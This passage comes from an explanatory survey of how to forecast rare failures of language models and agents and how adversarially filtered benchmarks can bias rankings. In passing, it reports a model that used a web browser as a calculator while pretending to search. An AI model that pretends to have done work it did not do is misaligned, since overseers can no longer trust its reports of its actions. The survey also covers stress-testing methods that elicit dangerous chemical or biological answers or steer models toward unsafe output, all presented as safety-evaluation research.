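The other two methods never look for an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations just before the output on n random inputs. It splits each activation into a part **a**, along a direction that matters for the target, and the remainder **b**. It then combines every **a** with every **b**:

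estimate = (number of pairs that produce the target) / n²

With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The method assumes that **a** and **b** are independent, but the calculation only makes them uncorrelated. A simpler baseline, GLD, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

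| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but they were imprecise. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a root-mean-square error of about a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 14 for always guessing the same number.

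Even these figures overstate how well the methods perform. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. In their comparison without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were too high. Their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, generally beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, but did worse when underestimates were weighted much more heavily.

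An estimate of zero is the most obvious case of missing a failure region. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations because search can be hopeless in principle. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

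Estimating failure rates is harder for real requests than in this set-up, because the words in a request are not independent and harmful behaviour rarely consists of one token. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, which would supply the missing probabilities. The estimate would then be a failure rate on the requests that the second model generates, which may differ from what users ask.

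### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, don't need the probability of any request, only a sample from the same distribution as real use. They measure each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers. A request can then provide information about risk even if the model never misbehaves during the test. The forecast takes four steps:

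1. Draw m test requests and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one request in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The distribution of the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families, and for one of them, the Gumbel, log S is nearly linear in the tail.

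Suppose the line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. On that line, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked the result against much larger sets. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

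| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest p among 10,000–90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, one answer per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

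To save time, most of these tests defined p as the probability of one fixed answer. A smaller test drew 100 to 500 answers per request and counted any that contained the key information. The average error for the highest p in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but 100 answers are too few to measure a p much below 1%, which left less room for large errors.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations to make it less safe and sampled from the altered model. They matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that p for one harmful request rose from 0.02% to 45% when another language model reworded it. A test set with only one version of each request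 can therefore miss most of the risk.

### Rare kinds of request

The line is reliable only if the tail follows the same pattern beyond the test and the sample contains the kinds of request that will produce the worst results. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), using real user prompts marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models.

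A correctly drawn random sample can still miss an important kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the ten highest test scores would then describe only the tail of ordinary prompts and could not reveal the rare, dangerous ones.

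Forecasts also become less accurate when a model's use after deployment differs from its use in testing. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. This raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of requests, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications.

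### Replaying real conversations

A developer with usage logs can sample real requests directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

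The researchers also compared replaying conversations with a standard test made of difficult real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of replies assisting violent wrongdoing in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Replay correctly predicted a fall, but on the difficult prompts the rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Among 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because neither model had failed any prompt in that category.

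For GPT-5.4, replay did only about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was better for most of the categories that changed substantially. Replay's worst forecast was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, changes in users' requests from one model to the next would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. Rates also varied within the life of a single model, often more than they did between models, although OpenAI's updates may explain some of that. A forecast therefore applies to the period its conversations came from.

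Outsiders can't sample these logs, and the study excluded business customers, users who had opted out and conversations with attached files. The best public substitute that Williams and colleagues tested was WildChat, a set of conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but they tested these forecasts only on OpenAI's models.

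Williams and colleagues point out that a replay of one million logged conversations will probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would be importance sampling without a formula for D.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of logged conversations as risky, and a tester replays 50,000 flagged and 50,000 unflagged ones. If 40 flagged conversations fail and no unflagged ones do, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 40/50,000, or 8 per million. The tester needs to know the flagged share, but not the probability of any single request. However, even with no failures in 50,000 runs, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be about 60 per million, so the true overall rate could be about eight times the estimate. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on what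 share of failures the classifier flags.

### Agents that take many steps

At the airline desk, an agent can succeed or fail at the same request depending on the reservations in the database, what the customer says next and whether a tool stops working. A log of requests doesn't record all of this, and the old agent's tool results stop being valid once a new agent takes a different action.

Williams and colleagues addressed this using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of that extra information, the second model chose the simulated session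 only 11.6% of the time. But the sessions came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, so this result may not extend to sessions whose environment wasn't saved.

Public data on agents are scarcer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell evaluations from real use, includes 145 real agent sessions, most of them coding. A sample of that size is more likely than not to miss any given kind of task that makes up less than 1 in 250 requests.

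Assuming a regular tail is also less safe when failures require an unusual environment. Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so a test of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 would almost certainly contain some. They fine-tuned the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast, which cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 14. Training it for higher returns did about as well.

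Cost rules out some of the methods. The smaller test by Jones and colleagues needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. For an agent that costs a dollar per run, the same design would cost at least a million dollars.

Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs. If the customer and the tools respond to each action in the same way whichever model took it, their probabilities cancel, leaving a weight that is a product of ratios for the model's own outputs, as Angell and colleagues show. But an agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, and a product of many ratios is unstable, as in the Interstate 80 simulation.

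Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this by adjusting a copy of the model until it produces the rare event more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows when the weights become unstable. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is useful for events this rare, but the sample count excludes the computation used to train the copy, and each estimate covers only one fixed prompt. Estimating a failure rate in use would still require a representative sample of requests and environments.

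## What each method's score says about robustness and ordinary performance

Rare-event simulation and the replay of logged conversations estimate typical-case performance. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) test by Rutherford and colleagues estimates robustness. The other methods choose settings in order to find a crash, train an agent or build a harder test, and their scores support narrower claims:

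| Method | Goal | Search signal | Guard against impossible settings | Uses the deployment distribution? | Claim its score supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive stress testing | Find a likely crash | Closeness to a crash, minus a penalty for unlikely disturbances | None at first; later versions add rules about blame | Only to judge which crashes are likely | The car can crash this way in the simulator |
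| Rare-event simulation | Estimate the crash rate | Miss distance | None, since unavoidable crashes count too | Yes | The crash rate under the assumed traffic model |
| PAIRED | Train an agent | Antagonist's return minus protagonist's | No reward when both agents fail | No | The protagonist does about as well as the antagonist |
| Robust PLR and ACCEL | Train an agent | Regret, estimated from the agent's own results | Low scores for levels the agent never solves | No | A level may be worth replaying |
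| Sampling for Learnability | Train an agent | p(1 − p) | Zero score for levels the agent never solves | No | The agent solves the level only sometimes |
| CVaR test | Measure robustness | Success rate in a first batch of runs | Draws only solvable levels | Optional | Average success on the worst of the sampled levels |
| BeTaL | Build a test of chosen difficulty | Gap between measured and target success rates | None; assumes the generated answers are correct | No | Success rate at one setting of the template |
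| TASTE | Build harder, more varied tasks | Plausibility of tool sequences, followed by added tricks | An agent with hints must solve each task | No | Success on deliberately tricky tasks |

Training methods and robustness tests should exclude impossible levels, but a crash rate should include unavoidable crashes because they also injure people.

Few testers have the full deployment distribution. Engineers can measure it for vehicle cut-ins. A developer with usage logs can sample requests from it without knowing how probable any of them is. SAMPLR needs the distribution only for the parameters an agent can't see.

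Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, point out that testing only the worst cases gives a different failure rate from random sampling. They also argue that neither a list of crashes nor a crash rate is enough, because neither tells an engineer which starting conditions are safe. Their alternative is to map a region that the system will almost never leave once it starts inside. If N runs from random points in the region all stay inside it, a tester can be confident at level 1 − β that at most a share ε of starting points lead out of it, provided that

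N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs end in an exit takes 2,995 runs without one. That share depends on the tester's own sampling distribution, so it isn't a failure rate in traffic.

### One agent, four types of request

An invented example makes these scores easier to compare. An airline desk receives four types of request, and the agent's success rate is the same for every request of a given type. A perfect agent would always succeed on the first three types. The fourth requires something the desk's tools can't do.

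| Type of request | Share of requests | Agent's success | Regret | Learnability | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 90% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 18% |
| Several passengers | 8% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Misleading records | 1.5% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Impossible | 0.5% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Typical-case performance is the average weighted by the shares:

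0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.015 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.95

A minimax adversary picks the impossible requests, a regret-maximising program picks those with misleading records, and a search for high learnability picks those with several passengers. The same agent would therefore score 0%, 20% and 70% on the three resulting tests. BeTaL could produce a score of 20% or 70%, depending on whether the designer asked for a success rate of 25% or 75%.

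Almost half of the failures come from requests with several passengers, so a developer who wants to raise the average should probably start with those. Learnability is also highest for this type, but only by coincidence, because it doesn't depend on how common each type is.

If a test contains equal numbers of all four types, the agent scores 47%. The tester can recover the 95% by multiplying each type's result by its true share divided by its share of the test (3.6 for routine requests and 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02 for the others). This works only if the tester knows the true shares.

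Even with the right weights, running equal numbers of each type of request is an inefficient way to estimate the average. With 1,000 runs, it gives a standard error of 0.61 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for requests drawn at their natural frequencies and 0.42 for the most efficient split. That split uses about two thirds of the runs on routine requests, which the agent handles best, over a quarter on requests with several passengers, and under 5% on those with misleading records. It uses none on impossible requests, which are already known to fail, but still counts them as failures in the average.

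For robustness, the tester can take the CVaR over the worst 5% of solvable requests. These are all the requests with misleading records, about 1.5%, and enough of those with several passengers to make up the other 3.5%:

(1.5 × 20% + 3.5 × 70%) / 5 = 55%

This assumes that the tester scores the selected requests on fresh runs. It also depends on how common each type is. If the three solvable types were equally common, the worst 5% would all have misleading records and the CVaR would be 20%.

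Suppose the sampler never draws an impossible request, perhaps because a validity check removes them. The estimated failure rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, and no one could tell from the results that these requests were missing. The error is small only because impossible requests are rare. If the sampler instead missed the requests with several passengers, the estimate would be 2.8%, a little over half the true rate.

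### A second agent reverses the ranking

A second agent succeeds on 97% of routine requests, 80% of those with several passengers, 60% of those with misleading records and none of the impossible ones.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical-case performance | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Equal numbers of all four types | 47% | 59% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of solvable requests | 55% | 74% |
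| Requests with the highest regret (misleading records) | 20% | 60% |

The second agent scores three times as high as the first on requests selected by regret, but slightly lower overall. In every 1,000 requests, it fails 18 more routine requests than the first agent, but 8 fewer with several passengers and 6 fewer with misleading records, which makes 4 more failures in total.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula that shows how little a large lead on selected tasks can mean overall. If W is the share of tasks that a benchmark leaves out, then

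overall difference = (1 − W) × difference on the tasks kept + W × difference on the tasks left out

A test made up only of misleading records leaves out 98.5% of requests. The second agent leads by 40 points on that test, but the first agent leads by 1.0 point on everything else. A lead of 0.6 points there would cancel out the second agent's advantage, so the first agent scores higher across all requests.

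The overall ranking is fragile too. If requests with misleading records made up about 2.5% of the total instead of 1.5%, with routine requests reduced by the same amount, the two agents would have equal overall scores. The ranking also weights all failures equally. If a failure on a request with misleading records is more than about 1.7 times as serious as any other failure, the second agent is the better choice, even with the original mix of requests.

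Choosing a separate test for each agent can produce another ranking. The second agent's learnability is highest on requests with misleading records (0.24), while the first agent's is highest on those with several passengers. If each agent were tested on the type of request where its learnability is highest, the first would score 70% and the second 60%, although the second is better at both types. CVaR is also generally calculated on different requests for different agents, but always on the same share of them, so the scores remain comparable.

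### Why testers want hard tests

Hard tests can distinguish agents with far fewer runs than typical cases require. After ten runs per agent, the 40-point gap on misleading records is about two standard errors wide. It takes about 24,000 runs per agent for the 0.4-point gap in typical-case performance to be two standard errors wide, and most of those runs would be routine requests that both agents handle correctly.

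An average can also hide a serious weakness, as it did in the robot navigation experiments by Rutherford and colleagues. *A Matter of TASTE* makes a similar argument about language-model agents, and one of its criteria for a good benchmark is the ability to separate strong agents from weak ones.

These are good reasons to build hard tests, and a developer can act on the results. In the airline example, a hard test would support the claim that the second agent copes much better with misleading records, but not that it is better overall.

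### Tests chosen against one model

If a program selects questions because one model gets them wrong, the test may also be unfairly hard for that model compared with others of similar ability.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four sets of questions about language and common sense. They filtered the questions with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of the questions produced by one model, called the adversary. AFLite removes every question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly, then repeats the process on the remaining questions.

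Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and random guessing scores about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. When the adversary and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

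Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be unstable because the filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models, or because the scores are so close to chance that a few lucky answers reorder the models. The second explanation is plausible for MNLI, but luck alone would sometimes have moved an adversary up the ranking.

Tests that people write to fool a particular model seem to have the same problem. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, a leading model at the time. Most models scored at about chance on these rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues don't draw a strong conclusion from only two such datasets.

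### Defective questions

AFLite also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, and did so more when the adversary was stronger. Some of these questions may be hard but fair, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which makes them similar to impossible settings.

Keeping only the questions that an adversary fails concentrates defects in the test. Suppose that 2% of questions have a wrong answer key and that the adversary fails all of these and 5% of the rest. Then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, of the questions kept are defective. With a better adversary that fails only 1% of the sound questions, the share rises to 67%.

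Even expert-written tests often contain defects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. In many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong. As a result, the published scores substantially understated how well leading models solve well-posed problems. A low score on a hard test can therefore reflect errors in the answer key as well as weaknesses in the model, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

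### How large the penalty is

Some newer benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models instead of a single adversary. Li proves that a model's own vote can't raise its score on the questions kept, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers it used for filtering. For example, a panel of four might keep a question only if at most one member gets it right. If exactly one of the other three is right, the fourth member's answer decides whether the question stays. A correct answer removes a question that member would have scored on, and a wrong answer keeps one it fails.

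This penalty shrinks as the panel grows. Li simulated random panels using stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 percentage points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96 models, the difference was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

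About two thirds of the penalty disappeared when Li scored the panel's members on answers to a reworded version of the same tasks that the filter hadn't used. Much of the penalty therefore seems to come from the particular answers used in filtering. The rest remained, which suggests that the filter had also found a weakness that the new wording didn't remove.

The penalty can also affect other models in the same family. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models scored 0.66 points lower on average than they would have with a more varied panel. The effect is small, but it could change the outcome of a close comparison.

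Evidence that filtering reverses rankings is weaker. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 tasks, chosen partly by how many models solve them. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 were ordered differently on this subset than on the full set, but random subsets of the same size typically reorder 615 to 975 pairs. The evidence was not strong enough for Li to establish a reversal in any pair.

The results for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, are mixed. Its developers removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared how models ranked on the original MMLU questions that survived with how they ranked on all the questions. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 in random subsets, but these changes were mostly among models that were close to guessing on the surviving questions. Among models that scored at least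 30%, the number of changes was similar to that in random subsets.

Li found 36 clear reversals after adding models derived from the panel's members. In each, the model that fell behind was derived from one of two Llama 2 models, whose family had held four of the eight votes. This fits the fairness objection well, although the later review may also have affected which questions were kept.

### Do newer generated tasks have the same bias?

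Dsouza and colleagues answer the fairness objection by noting that settings tuned on o4-mini were also difficult for two other models. But in Phang and colleagues' experiments, filtering made the tests harder for almost every model and still lowered the score of the model used as the adversary the most. To rule out a bias against o4-mini, Dsouza and colleagues would have to show that its score fell no more than the scores of models of similar ability.

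BeTaL has one advantage over a filter, which is that it generates new tasks from the setting it chooses. O4-mini's unlucky answers during the search therefore don't carry over to the final test, although a real weakness of the model would.

In TASTE's AppWorld experiment, the two target models lost 38% of their base scores on average, and the two DeepSeek models lost 32%. With 50 tasks and one run per model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

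On TASTE's new airline tasks, Gemini-3-Flash's rank depends on which model simulates the customer. Among the five agents tested with both customer models, it ranked third when Gemini-3-Flash also played the customer and first when GPT-5.2 did. On the original tasks, it ranked first with either customer. Gemini models wrote the new tasks and made them harder, but these results don't show a consistent penalty for the Gemini agent.

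### Close rankings can change without an adversary

The choice of questions can affect how models rank even when nobody selects the questions for difficulty. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), different ways of sampling the questions changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and could reverse the order of two models.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions on which model families differed least after adjusting for ability, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. To avoid choosing questions with the same models they scored, they divided the models' owners into two groups, used one group's models to choose the questions and scored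 the other group's models, then swapped the groups.

The overall rankings hardly changed, but in four of the five benchmarks 31 to 47% of the close pairs changed order, compared with 11 to 25% for random subsets of the same length and mix. In the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third changed order in both cases. No family did consistently better across the benchmarks, so these results don't show that the original tests favoured one of them. They suggest that a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one model is better, whether or not the test is adversarial.

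### What testers should report

Several practices would answer most of the fairness objection. Li recommends that developers name the models used to filter a benchmark and their families, state the filtering rule and how it treats ties, and keep each model's result on each question. Scores for the filtering models and their relatives should appear separately from the rest. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure the test's difficulty and recommend evaluating a wide range of models.

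Testers can also reduce the bias itself. A larger panel lowers the penalty for a model's own vote, and a more varied one lowers the penalty for its family. Scoring fresh answers removes the part of the penalty that comes from chance. Choosing questions with one group of models and scoring another, as Zheng and Yang did, removes a model's direct influence on its own test, but both groups may still contain related models. None of these measures removes defective questions, so experts should check at least a sample of the questions that all or most models fail.

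When a hard test changes a ranking, it is useful to compare the number of pairs it reorders with the number reordered by random subsets of the full test of the same size. If the hard test reorders no more pairs than the random subsets do, its smaller size is enough to explain the new order.

Even a fair hard test doesn't measure typical performance. Testers can address this by publishing results for each type of task, along with the number of runs and how they chose the settings. Another airline could then combine the two airline agents' success rates with its own mix of requests and costs to work out which agent would serve it better.
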